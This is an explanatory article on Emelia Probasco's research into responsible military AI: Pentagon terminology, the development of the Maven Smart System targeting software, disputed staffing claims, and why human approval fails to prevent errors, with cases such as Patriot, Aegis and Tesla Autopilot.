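# Emelia Probasco on responsible military AI and the lessons of Ukraine

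## Who is Emelia Probasco, and what does she mean by responsible AI?

Emelia Probasco is a former US Navy officer who studies how armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI). She has published most of her research through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University. Much of it concerns the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War. She argues that the Pentagon should adopt AI faster in some areas, and that safe use depends more on clear terms, trained people and well-designed organisations than on a person approving each step.

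Probasco holds degrees from the US Naval Academy and from Oxford, where she was a Rhodes Scholar. She completed two deployments to the Indo-Pacific as a surface warfare officer, one of the officers who run the Navy's ships. She also wrote speeches for the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's most senior officer, and taught political science at the Naval Academy. She then became chief communications officer at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory before moving to CSET, where, as a senior fellow, she led research on international military uses of AI. In October 2026, her CSET profile listed her as a non-resident senior fellow and gave no new employer. Her work at CSET also covers Chinese military procurement, most recently in *China's Military AI Wish List* (February 2026), a study of thousands of requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army published in 2023 and 2024.

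A few terms recur in her writing. A decision support system is software that gathers and analyses data, then presents information or options to a person who decides. The Pentagon's Maven Smart System is an example. A human in the loop is a person who must approve an AI system's output before it takes effect. Responsible AI is the Pentagon's term for developing and using AI lawfully, reliably and under accountable human direction. Trustworthy AI is a broader term, common in research and civilian policy, for AI with properties such as reliability, safety, security and explainability.

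### From principles to terms that engineers can test

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020: its systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The deputy secretary of defense reaffirmed them in May 2021, and in June 2022 the department issued a plan for putting them into practice, the "Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway". One of its tasks was to standardise the language, which Probasco took up the same year in CSET's *A Common Language for Responsible AI*.

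Her argument starts with the many people who have to act on a principle. A policymaker writes it down. A programme manager turns it into contract requirements, and an engineer then has to trade off properties such as accuracy and speed of response. An operator has to learn what the system can and cannot do, and write battle orders and maintenance routines to fit. If one word covers several ideas, each of these people can read it differently and still believe they are complying.

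Her clearest example is the word "reliable," which the Pentagon defines to cover a system's safety, security and effectiveness within its defined uses. An engineer cannot verify all three together because they involve different questions and skills. Effectiveness is about whether the system does its job. Testing security requires specialists in hacking and in attacks on machine learning. Safety may involve what the system does when it loses communications.

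Probasco saw little reason for the Pentagon to write its own definitions. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, was already drafting an AI Risk Management Framework with definitions that companies, academics and other governments had helped shape during a planned 18 months of public discussion. NIST had also compared its terms with those of the OECD, the proposed EU AI Act and a US executive order. Shared terms would let the Pentagon deal with suppliers and allies in words they already used. She also saw a practical merit in the framework, which replaced the question of whether an AI system is trustworthy with whether it is trustworthy enough for a given situation, once its users have taken given precautions.

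The two vocabularies overlap only roughly, so she sorted the Pentagon's principles one by one.

| Pentagon principle | What the Pentagon's definition covers | Probasco's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Well-defined uses, with safety, security and effectiveness tested across the life cycle | Use NIST's "reliability" and put the other ideas under separate terms |
| Governable | The system fulfils its intended functions, and people can deactivate it if it misbehaves | Use NIST's "safe", with "accuracy" for the intended functions |
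| Equitable | Deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Use NIST's "managing bias", which continues after deployment |
| Responsible | Personnel exercise judgment and care and remain responsible for the AI | Keep |
| Traceable | Relevant personnel understand the technology and its use; methods and data are open to audit | Keep, and consider splitting out its parts |

She would add six NIST terms to these: accuracy, robustness, transparency, explainability, interpretability and privacy. The Pentagon's definition of "traceable" already mentioned transparency, but its guidance left the other five implicit at best. The distinction between explainability and interpretability matters in the field. A junior operator under stress needs to know what an output means (interpretability). Knowing how the algorithm produced it (explainability) is more useful to a leader who has time to question the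 algorithm's assumptions.

Reliability is an example of a principle that can be turned into a test. NIST, following an international standard, defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". An engineer must specify what each phrase means for a particular system. Probasco's example is an algorithm that must correctly recognise mobile missile carriers 99.99 percent of the time. It stops being reliable if its performance drifts until it recognises only 98 percent and mistakes the rest for, say, passenger buses. At 99.99 percent it misses one carrier in 10,000, and at 98 percent it misses 200. A tester can set the threshold, assemble labelled images from the terrain where the unit will operate, and repeat the measurement at set intervals.

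Even then the definition is incomplete, because a recognition rate for missile carriers does not count the buses that the algorithm mislabels as carriers, and that error is more likely to kill civilians. A programme manager has to set a separate limit for it. Where buses vastly outnumber carriers, the limit would have to be very strict, since even a low rate of false alarms could produce more false targets than real ones.

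Probasco kept "responsible" and "traceable" because they depend on military command. NIST can only advise developers and inform the public, while the Pentagon has authority over both the people who build a system and those who use it. A commander who sends an autonomous vehicle to a place where its presence could escalate a conflict is answerable for that judgment, even if the vehicle does nothing aggressive. "Traceable" requires that "relevant personnel" have an "appropriate understanding" of the technology, which raises the question of which service members should qualify to use a system, and how. She called this burden "mostly an issue of people, not of technology", and she returns to this view in her later work on training and organisation.

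She supports her case with reasoning and hypothetical examples. She cites failures of civilian systems, such as facial recognition that identified innocent people as criminals, but no Pentagon programme that went wrong because its staff understood a word in different ways. She also concedes that even the best taxonomy cannot prevent disaster if officials treat it as a box-ticking exercise.

### How researchers and governments use the same words

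*The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI* (Probasco, Toney and Curlee, 2023) examines whether researchers and policymakers mean the same thing when they use the same words, which matters if the Pentagon is to borrow from civilian research. The title refers to a character in *The Princess Bride* who tells another that a word he keeps using does not mean what he thinks it means.

The team began with 2,324,124 papers from 2010 to 2021 that a CSET classifier had labelled as AI research. They took their keywords from the first full version of NIST's framework. They dropped "valid" and "accurate", which fit almost any AI paper, and added "trust", which left 13 keywords. At least one of these appeared in the title or abstract of 322,209 papers, or about 14 percent. Since 2016 the number of such papers had grown faster than AI research as a whole.

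A count of this kind cannot separate one meaning from another, so the researchers also reviewed by hand the 50 most cited papers of 2021 for each keyword, 650 in all. Most keywords usually matched NIST's sense, but the exceptions were large:

- More than half of the "reliability" papers fitted NIST's definition. About a third used AI to make something else more reliable, such as a tunnel-boring machine.
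- Roughly half of the "safety" papers concerned the safety of AI. The others applied AI to safety problems in fields such as construction and medicine.
- About half of the "security" papers applied AI to security problems, usually in computer networks. Eight more mentioned security only in passing, for instance food security as a reason to monitor crops.
- Nearly two-thirds of the "bias" papers used the word in a technical sense, for a component that an algorithm needs in order to work. Only about a third dealt with racial or gender bias or with ways to address bias. (The report's own summary calls the split even, which does not match its detailed count.)

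A policymaker who assumed that more "safety" papers meant more research on safe AI could therefore be wrong about half of the most cited ones. The researchers acknowledged that highly cited papers may not be typical. Their search also covered only English, which left out nearly all the papers in the Chinese database they used.

Governments differ as well, though less sharply. Probasco and Curlee (2023), in *The Inigo Montoya Problem for Trustworthy AI (International Version)*, compared guidance from the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom. The terms accountability, explainability, fairness, privacy, security and transparency appeared consistently, but the details varied. Canada names the official who answers for an automated system in government, while the Australian, Japanese and American documents set out no such process. British guidance says that people should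 be able to discuss an AI decision with a competent human being, and no other country in the study specifies how to deliver an explanation. Several of the documents call for human oversight without settling whether a person should approve every action or be "on the loop", watching the system and stepping in when necessary.

Probasco and Curlee did not regard these as serious disagreements, but they worried that the differences would harden once countries built regulations on them, and then hinder trade and the ability of allies' systems to work together. The evidence is more relevant to trade than to joint military operations, because the documents are largely civilian. The British ones concern data protection, and the Canadian directive covers administrative decisions about members of the public.

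The other publication study looked for communities of researchers instead of words. In *Who Cares About Trust?*, Toney and Probasco (2023) used CSET's Map of Science, which groups papers into clusters based on their citations of one another. Papers in a cluster tend to share a problem or a method, even if they use different vocabulary. Toney and Probasco found 18 clusters in which at least 25 percent of the papers contained one of the 13 keywords. They read the titles of the core papers in each and judged all of them relevant, including some whose titles used none of the keywords. Six of the clusters dealt with adversarial attacks, which are deliberate attempts to fool or corrupt an AI model. Others dealt with explainable AI, algorithmic fairness, and federated learning, a way of training a model without collecting everyone's data in one place. The 18 clusters held about 30,000 articles from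 the previous five years, according to *Exploring trustworthy AI research with the Map of Science, part 2*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory.

AI papers that mentioned reliability appeared in 15,103 clusters, compared with 2,620 for privacy, 958 for fairness and 608 for accountability. Toney and Probasco concluded that reliability, safety and robustness are general measures used across AI research, while privacy, fairness and explainability have become specialties. The clusters are more useful than a raw count to a Pentagon official looking for expertise, because they identify particular groups of researchers. However, the figure of 18 depends on the 25 percent threshold, which excludes relevant work in clusters below it.

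Accountability stands out in all of these studies. *Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024) combined the keyword and country findings and reported that accountability was among the most frequent terms in policy documents and the rarest in research. In 2021 it appeared in 276 papers, compared with 14,812 for reliability. The highly cited papers that used the term mostly discussed the concept and seldom proposed a way to achieve it. One plausible reason is that accountability belongs to people and offices. An engineer can measure how often a model errs, but can't settle who should bear the blame by changing the model.

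None of these figures measures whether any AI system is trustworthy, and the studies tested no deployed systems, military or civilian. An abstract containing the phrase "reliable results" is counted whether or not the results hold up, and a system can pass demanding tests without anyone publishing a paper about it. Because the 14 percent is based on wording, it doesn't measure effort either. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* has a similar figure for funding, estimating from a sample of grants that 10 to 15 percent of the AI funding from one directorate of the US National Science Foundation supported trustworthy AI research between 2018 and 2022.

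### What became of the shared vocabulary

The Pentagon does not appear to have made the change of terms that Probasco proposed. In October 2026 *Artificial Intelligence*, a review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, still described responsible AI as the approach that carries out the Pentagon's own ethical principles. But the department uses its terms loosely. A Department of the Air Force web page, still online in March 2026, summarises the principles as "trust, accountability, and reliability", though only reliability closely resembles one of the five official principles.

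Civilian definitions have not converged either. NIST released its *Glossary* of trustworthy AI, meant for every sector, as a beta version with a final release to follow. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026), a paper based on discussions among institute leaders at George Washington University, found no widespread agreement on what "trustworthy AI" means and attributed this to different worldviews rather than a technical gap. If that is right, better definitions will not produce agreement on the umbrella term. Probasco's narrower proposal could avoid this problem, because people with opposed ideas of trust can still agree on how often an algorithm may miss a missile carrier.

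The larger change came in January 2026, when the Pentagon's leadership issued a new AI strategy with a section headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'". Defense One (2026) reported that the section bars models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and that the strategy requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". GAO summarised the new meaning of responsible AI as using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications, with objectivity as a primary criterion for buying a model. The department now has two meanings for the phrase. The 2020 principles use it for the judgment of the people who build and use a system and the qualities of the system itself, while the 2026 strategy uses it mainly for what a supplier may forbid and how a supplier may shape a model's answers. Probasco had warned about this confusion, and the newer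 meaning does not include error rates for engineers to test or limits for operators to learn.

Putting the older principles into practice has been slow as well. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office leads that work. By February 2026, the department had reported 378 uses of AI. GAO found that the office faces challenges with collaboration and its workforce. It recommended that the office act on its workforce needs and define roles and responsibilities in the forum that discusses and resolves responsible AI issues. Officials acknowledged that projects do not always closely follow the guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

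## How was the Maven Smart System built, and what should the Pentagon learn from it?

In August 2020, six months after the Pentagon adopted its ethical principles for AI, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran its first experiment with the Maven Smart System. The test did not go especially well, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). But within two years, the system had become central to how the Corps chose its targets. Probasco wrote *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) to explain how that happened and what the rest of the Pentagon could copy.

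Her team interviewed members of the Corps, Pentagon intelligence officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, watched one development exercise in June 2023, and drew on contract records and press reports. CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, Probasco's former employer, had a formal agreement with the Corps that gave them access to training events and data from the system. This access made the account detailed, but it also meant relying on many people who had a stake in the project's reputation. Because the study covers one successful project and no failed ones, it cannot show which features led to the success.

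### The path of a target

Project Maven began in April 2017, when Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to bring AI into military operations and put Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence colonel, in charge. The military was collecting more drone video than its analysts could watch. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data analysis company Palantir stepped in. Today "Maven" covers many AI projects, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Some of those projects produce models that recognise objects in images. The Maven Smart System is the software military staff use to see the results and act on them. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed and tested its own version in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon.

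The Maven Smart System combines data from satellites, drones and radars on a single map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that may be a target. An analyst checks the model's label, and the staff then establish the object's exact location, whether they may lawfully strike it, and how urgent the target is. The software lists the weapons within reach and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. A request goes up the chain of command, and once a person approves it, the system sends the target data and the order to fire to the Army's artillery control software. Afterwards analysts examine new images of the site and store their damage assessment in the same system.

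Military staff were already doing most of this before Maven, largely by hand. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the work had been spread across eight or nine systems, with people "literally moving detections left and right". Much of the gain therefore comes from combining data and ending the copying between systems, and only part of it comes from image recognition.

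### Ninety days at a time

The Army first offered Cukor a military intelligence brigade as a partner, but he wanted to tie intelligence more closely to operations. He found allies in Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer in the Corps, and General Michael "Erik" Kurilla, who championed the project there. Kurilla judged progress by how efficiently the Corps could find and engage targets, not by software milestones, so the developers could change direction as long as targeting improved.

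The Maven team worked in 90-day cycles. O'Callaghan set goals, companies changed the software, and soldiers tried the result in exercises that ranged from basic simulations to firing live rounds at practice targets. The soldiers' complaints then fed into the next cycle. A conventional purchase would have fixed detailed requirements at the start. Probasco credits flexible contracts with making this approach possible, above all an Army Research Laboratory "broad agency announcement", an open call for research proposals that supplied 70 percent of the funding.

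The contractor ECS Federal acted as integrator, recruiting other companies and dropping them when the project no longer needed them. Sometimes the programme gave several companies the same task to see whose approach worked best. At various times it had two interface designers, two cloud providers and several suppliers of computer vision. ECS also adapted a network it had built for sharing information in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, so that companies new to defence work could start sooner. Another firm, MORSE, tested the software continuously. Probasco confirmed that at least 21 companies took part, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. Just under half of the companies she identified had fewer than 500 employees. Palantir began as a subcontractor and later won a direct contract as the main supplier of the interface and workflow software.

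Company engineers sat beside soldiers in exercises and went with them on deployments. In one case, soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and they worked with its developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. Probasco had described this kind of drift in her example of the mobile missile carriers. She gives no error rates, however, so readers cannot tell how much accuracy fell or how often soldiers failed to notice.

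She gives much of the credit to leaders who were "trilingual", meaning fluent in military operations, technology and government purchasing. Cukor had supervised acquisition for the Marine Corps, and O'Callaghan's colleagues said that he understood both the limits of AI and the details of Army contracts. The DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reviewed Maven's contracts in 2022 and found that the team had managed them successfully, though the review did not test the algorithms. The inspector general also asked the team to write down its procedures so that the work could continue when people left, and closed the recommendation after the team did so.

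### Obstacles and recommendations

The project met resistance inside the Pentagon. Moving money and technology from intelligence analysis to artillery disrupted the intelligence community's plans. Company leaders said some officials treated their staff as "dirty contractors". Soldiers at first doubted that AI could help artillery. Companies started work before they had a contract, and some accepted a loss, either out of a sense of mission or because the technical problem interested them. Probasco admired this but recognised that a start-up without reserves can't work unpaid, so the arrangement favours established firms.

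Her recommendations follow from these observations:

- Senior leaders should clear administrative hurdles and judge teams by results in the field.
- The Pentagon should train and promote officers with all three kinds of expertise, and bend its personnel rules to keep them in place while a project is advancing.
- Operational units should have their own money to experiment, with engineers working alongside them.
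- Where the Pentagon cannot contract quickly enough itself, it should hire integrators and hold them to account for recruiting outside companies.
- Units should be able to draw on a shared library of vetted software.
- Companies need prompt payment and a clear signal that successful work will have a long-term budget.

Any programme office can adopt a 90-day cycle, but it would be harder to reproduce the Corps's combination of a sympathetic general, a deputy secretary's backing and two unusually well-qualified colonels. Probasco notes that earlier studies of rapid military innovation reached similar conclusions about leadership and flexible contracts. This strengthens her case, but it also suggests that the Pentagon has known these lessons for years without routinely applying them.

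### Did 20 people match 2,000?

The best-known claim about the system comes from the same report. Probasco wrote that the Corps had shown "an ability to match the performance of the time-critical targeting cell" of the 2003 Iraq war, which she says is widely viewed as the most efficient in US military history. The Corps's cell had roughly 20 people, while the earlier one benefited from more than 2,000 staff.

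She cites no source for the comparison and does not define performance. It could mean targets per hour, minutes from detection to firing, or the share of targets that staff identified correctly, and each would need different evidence. She also doesn't say who counts towards either total. The 20 may exclude the engineers who kept the software running, and some of the 2,000 may have had other duties. Satellites, networks and computers also improved in the two decades between the two cells, so the Maven software can't account for the whole reduction. A fairer test would have the same staff work through the same targets with and without the system.

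Later accounts repeat the figure but do not confirm it. CSIS quotes the passage and dates the result to exercises in 2023 and 2024. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also cite it, but date it to 2022 and attribute the analysis to CSET and the Applied Physics Laboratory, the two organisations that had the agreement with the Corps. The wording has also become stronger. In the 2024 wording, the Corps had matched an earlier cell's performance, whereas the 2026 report refers to "20 do the work of 2,000" improvements and looks for other military tasks that could yield them.

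Exercises let soldiers try AI tools under what Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* calls "realistic, but controlled, conditions". They can show that a small staff can move a target through every step, and how long that takes. They are weaker evidence about decoys, jammed communications or civilians who arrive unexpectedly, because the organisers decide how much of that to include. In the 2026 campaign against Iran, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That showed the system can support large operations, but not how many staff the strikes required or how many were correct.

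Army leaders hoped that firing units would eventually make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, including decisions not to fire. If 20 people shared that work equally, with one person making each decision, they would have 72 seconds per decision. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that capable systems may lead commanders to underestimate how many people and how much time a complex judgment needs.

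### From artillery to air power

*Beyond Targeting*, which Probasco wrote with her CSET colleague Igor Mikolic-Torreira, asks where else such software could help. They define an AI decision support system by six functions, all of which it must perform:

- take in data of many kinds and keep them in one up-to-date store;
- generate information suited to each user's role;
- let users build their own displays and reports;
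- automate steps that carry out a decision;
- share the store with other authorised users;
- exchange data directly with existing military systems.

An image classifier or a chatbot would not qualify by itself. One of their two case studies is ammunition. Artillery that fires faster runs out of shells sooner, and the Army plans resupply from unit reports that have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. The other, more ambitious case is the joint air tasking cycle, the process US forces use to plan a day of air strikes.

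The cycle, which dates from the Vietnam War, takes 72 hours from a commander's guidance to the start of the flying day. Planners have to match each target to a weapon, each weapon to an aircraft, and each aircraft to a crew, a refuelling tanker and often an escort. Only a few aircraft stand ready for urgent targets. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two authors watched General Tommy Franks grow frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit targets that had suddenly become priorities.

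| Stage | Hours before flying begins | Main product | What the software could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72–60 | Air operations directive | Outside the study |
| Target development | 60–36 | Prioritised target list | Replace separate spreadsheets and slides with one shared record |
| Weapons and allocation | 48–18 | Master air attack plan | Gather data for the people choosing weapons, then schedule the aircraft |
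| Writing the orders | 18–12 | Air tasking order and related instructions | Draft the documents for people to review |
| Execution | 0, then 24 hours of flying | Sorties | Outside the study |
| Assessment | During and after | Damage assessment | Outside the study, as existing tools already help |

In the present process, if planners move a building from the target list to the no-strike list but another headquarters still has yesterday's spreadsheet, its crews may bomb the building. A shared record would reduce that risk. The largest time saving would probably come from allocation, where adding one target late can force changes throughout the plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco compare allocation to the scheduling that FedEx, UPS and Amazon do every day, and suggest that it might take a few hours instead of the current 12 to 18.

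These are estimates for software that does not yet exist, and one of them is too high. The report says the software would speed up steps that take 60 of the 72 hours. That figure adds up the three middle stages, but target development and weapons planning overlap by 12 hours, so the three stages take 48 hours from start to finish. The manpower estimates rely on an Air Force dissertation from 2005, although the authors checked its timeline against a 2024 manual. They also acknowledge that a faster process seldom helps much unless commanders change who decides, who checks and who supervises.

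### The data are harder than the software

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that data is a bigger problem than software. Companies already run scheduling programs of this size, but they also keep current records of every vehicle, warehouse and worker. The Pentagon's equivalent records are scattered across squadrons, depots and transport companies, often in local spreadsheets. For example, a squadron may have two suitable aircraft and two pilots free to strike a target that requires a particular long-range missile. If the system doesn't include the pilots' qualifications, someone still has to call the squadron and ask whether they may fire that missile.

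Units guard such data, sometimes because they worry that outsiders will misread the records or overlook their limits. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call these concerns reasonable, but think units should address them by helping to design the system instead of withholding the data. Centralising the data also carries a risk they don't list, that an enemy who broke into a single store of fuel, weapons and crew records would learn a great deal about what US forces lack.

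The January 2026 memorandum that changed what the Pentagon means by responsible AI also told the chief digital and AI office to enforce the department's data-sharing rules, and told the services to keep catalogues of their data and how to access it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco welcome this and see top-level support as stronger than ever, but the history they recount gives reason for doubt. The Pentagon promised to improve data sharing in 2006 and issued further directions in 2007, 2013, 2015 and 2021. Those efforts helped with sharing intelligence and the locations of friendly units, but made little progress on data about trucks, ammunition and crews. Another order from the top will not solve the problem if the cause is that units bear the risk of sharing their data while others get the benefit.

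### Allies and politics

*Coalition Operations* (CSET, September 2026), which Probasco wrote with Sophie Mayo and Lauren Kahn, studies four uses of AI in allied operations: building a common picture of the battlefield, supporting coalition targeting decisions, speeding up decisions about which information an ally may see, and translating between languages. Staff currently track each country's restrictions on its own forces in what the report calls "enormous spreadsheets". The Maven Smart System can already limit what users see based on their role and clearance, which helped NATO members join a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023.

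NATO quickly adopted its version of Maven, which received initial security accreditation in six months and full approval in a year, while accreditation on US networks can take 18 months. This compares one NATO case with a slow American one, and speed alone does not show that the checks were equally thorough. CSET's *Outpaced* (August 2026) describes the US accreditation process as a major barrier to delivering secure systems quickly, despite decades of attempted reform. *In applying AI to military decision-making, the IP4 should learn from NATO* (2026), by Probasco, Mayo and Kahn, draws lessons from NATO for Australia, Japan, South Korea and New Zealand.

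Politics may slow the next steps. Allied governments face opposition at home to deals with Palantir and other American suppliers, and the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic has added to doubts about those suppliers' reliability. Some allies also question how far the United States will support them, and want "sovereign" AI that they control. Countries that buy separately may protect themselves from American decisions, but they would have to make their systems work together, which is the problem the software was meant to ease.

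### From experiment to permanent programme

In March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, directed that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, which gives it an approved place in the long-term budget. Other parts of Project Maven had that status by 2024. Feinberg moved oversight of the system to the chief digital and AI office, and the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system in the 2027 budget, according to CSIS. The system had about 20,000 users in May 2025. By September 2026 it had more than 100,000, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the department's AI chief as saying that the system had replaced "six, eight, ten" others.

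The decision is consistent with one of Probasco's recommendations from 2024, when she argued that companies needed the prospect of stable funding. But it also puts at risk some of what she admired about the project. Contractors had told her they liked working outside the usual programme office, and the project had kept rival suppliers in competition. A permanent programme could bring back fixed requirements and tie the Pentagon more closely to Palantir. Engineers also can't sit beside 100,000 users as they did with one small cell. As a partial remedy, her 2026 report with Mikolic-Torreira proposes that the chief digital and AI office send data and evaluation teams to the major commands and collect what they learn.

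Others see problems that money and leadership alone will not fix. CSIS points to an April 2025 review in which GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its wider effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The department had not set concrete goals or tracked progress towards them, and staff knew little about the lessons of earlier experiments. If that is right, removing hurdles could let each service build its own version faster.

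Another objection is that some of the hurdles may be useful safeguards. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argues in *AI Decision Support Systems* that these systems have escaped scrutiny because officials assume they leave human judgment intact, although the software shapes the options before a person sees them and its recommendations are hard to verify under time pressure. Probasco accepts much of the danger. Her 2026 report lists over-reliance on computers, faulty data and less cross-checking among the risks, and calls for training, certification and continuous testing. But she treats adoption as urgent and safeguards as work to do alongside it, while IAPS regards the lack of adequate safeguards as a growing danger to soldiers, allies and civilians as use spreads. The two positions conflict most directly over checks that take time. A security review or a data owner's refusal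 may be pointless delay or may catch a serious fault, so a policy of clearing obstacles needs some way to tell which before removing them.

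## Is it enough to keep a human in the loop?

Probasco argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough, because a person who must approve each output can still approve a wrong one. Several of her papers examine why that happens and what a commander can do about it. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) proposed three tests for deciding when to rely on a decision support system. The title alludes to the ancient king Croesus, who attacked Persia after an oracle told him that doing so would destroy a great empire, and ended up destroying his own. In 2025 CSET published a version for policymakers, *AI for Military Decision-Making*.

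### Three tests for a commander

A system's scope is the set of tasks its developers have defined and tested. A tool that works out what a sniper could see from a given spot has a narrow scope, so testers can check it thoroughly. Some companies have demonstrated something like an all-purpose "battle buddy" built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, proposes courses of action and sends commands to a drone. Without clear limits, operators are likely to use such a system for untested tasks, and its conversational style encourages them to treat it as a companion. Even a narrow tool can end up outside its tested scope if the setting changes. A model trained to find flooded buildings in images of Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia.

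The data test is whether the training data support the system's conclusions. Suppose one aircraft sends many readings from a single area, while units elsewhere have poor communications and send few. Both the software and its users may then give the well-covered area too much weight. Enemies also hide their rarest and most valuable weapons, which leaves few examples to learn from. Predictions about people are even weaker, because there have been at most hundreds of uprisings, far fewer than weather events. Probasco and her co-authors would have a system report that unrest followed in 90 percent of past cases with certain indicators, instead of reporting a 90 percent chance of an uprising. That is more honest, but users also need the number of cases, since nine out of ten is much weaker evidence than 900 out of 1,000.

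The last test is whether people understand the output and work in an organisation that lets them question it. The paper's example is Israel's use of the Lavender and Gospel targeting systems. According to press reports, staff used them under extensive oversight before October 2023. Policy then changed, and a source said, "We didn't go through them one by one". Asking the software to explain its output is not a reliable remedy. Language models can produce false explanations of how they reached an answer, and research has found that such explanations can make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

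All five of the paper's recommendations concern people:

- Commanders should set the time, place and conditions for using a system, and withdraw it when conditions change.
- Operators should train and qualify, with rigorous examinations for those involved in lethal decisions.
- Units should recertify often and share performance data with specialists.
- Each unit should have an officer who advises on AI risks. The conference paper calls this person an AI safety officer, and the CSET version a Responsible AI Officer.
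- That officer should record errors and harms, much as safety officers already report accidents.

The paper favours publishing some of these records, partly so that a rival is less likely to mistake a malfunction for an attack. It relies on argument and earlier research, and does not test whether units that follow its advice make fewer mistakes. It also acknowledges that commanders may not know how a system works, which makes the scope and data tests hard to apply without help from suppliers and independent testers.

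### Why people approve wrong answers

In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita examined automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even against other evidence. A person who trusts a system watches the system and the task less closely, and leaves the system more of the work than its designers intended. That person may then fail to act because no alarm sounded (an error of omission) or follow a wrong instruction (an error of commission). Both errors can also occur with systems that don't use AI. For example, the British Post Office trusted a faulty accounting system over the people who ran its branches, which led to 736 wrongful prosecutions.

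The report traces the bias to three sources and illustrates each with a case. The case for users is Tesla's Autopilot. In 2016, in the first fatal US crash involving Autopilot, the driver was watching a film and had ignored several alerts when the system failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings. Drivers received a written summary of the update, which they could skip, and no training. Four months later the US road safety regulator opened an investigation that covered the update.

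Aviation illustrates the role of technical design. Airbus aircraft stop pilots from exceeding certain limits, while Boeing's warn pilots but let them go further. Kahn and her co-authors judge that either approach can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it. Boeing did neither when it added software called MCAS to the 737 Max, and two crashes killed 346 people. This is a doubtful example of automation bias, because the pilots' difficulty was that Boeing had told them too little about the software, not that they trusted it too much. Air France Flight 447 is a better example. In 2009 ice disrupted its speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft amid numerous alerts, and later analysts worried that automation had eroded pilots' skills.

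Language models may make the problem worse. Defense One reported on Wharton research that found users spent less and less time checking a model's answers and relied on its judgment even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender".

### Patriot and Aegis

The third source of bias is the organisation, which the report examines by comparing two air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track incoming aircraft and missiles, guide interceptors towards them, and offer similar settings, from manual identification to automatic firing that a person can halt. Because the systems are so alike, we can learn a good deal about the two services from differences in how their crews use them.

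| | Army's Patriot | Navy's Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred way of working | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors help to identify each radar track, a task they can do by hand even in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Critics said it favoured "rote drills" over judgment | A manual warned that equipment could fail and placed responsibility on the sailors |
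| Disaster | In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units misidentified two coalition aircraft, and three people died | In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people |
| Human error | In some of the incidents, a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified track | The crew reported a climbing airliner as a descending military aircraft |

The Army had reasons for its preference, since Patriot had performed well in the 1991 Gulf War and a ballistic missile leaves a crew very little time. But crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. In at least some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in its semi-automatic mode, and the human in the loop approved the mistake. (In a third incident, coalition forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site.) The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, also found fault with Patriot's displays,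 software and operating rules. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later work on keeping Patriot crews alert, described a complex mixture of human and machine failures. Breaking Defense quotes an Army general, Michael Vane, on the difficulty of staying vigilant: "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic."

The crew of the *Vincennes* made the opposite error. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS *Stark*, a year earlier. According to Kahn and her co-authors, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew did not take this in. The passengers might have lived if the crew had trusted the system more.

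The comparison strongly supports the claim that human approval cannot prevent every disaster. It does not show which service has the safer approach, because it compares a few failures without counting the engagements that went well. The evidence about Navy training is also weaker than it looks. The manual dates from 1991, three years after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it cannot show what that crew had learned. It also required sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the right identification signal, so a crew can distrust its equipment and still be too ready to fire.

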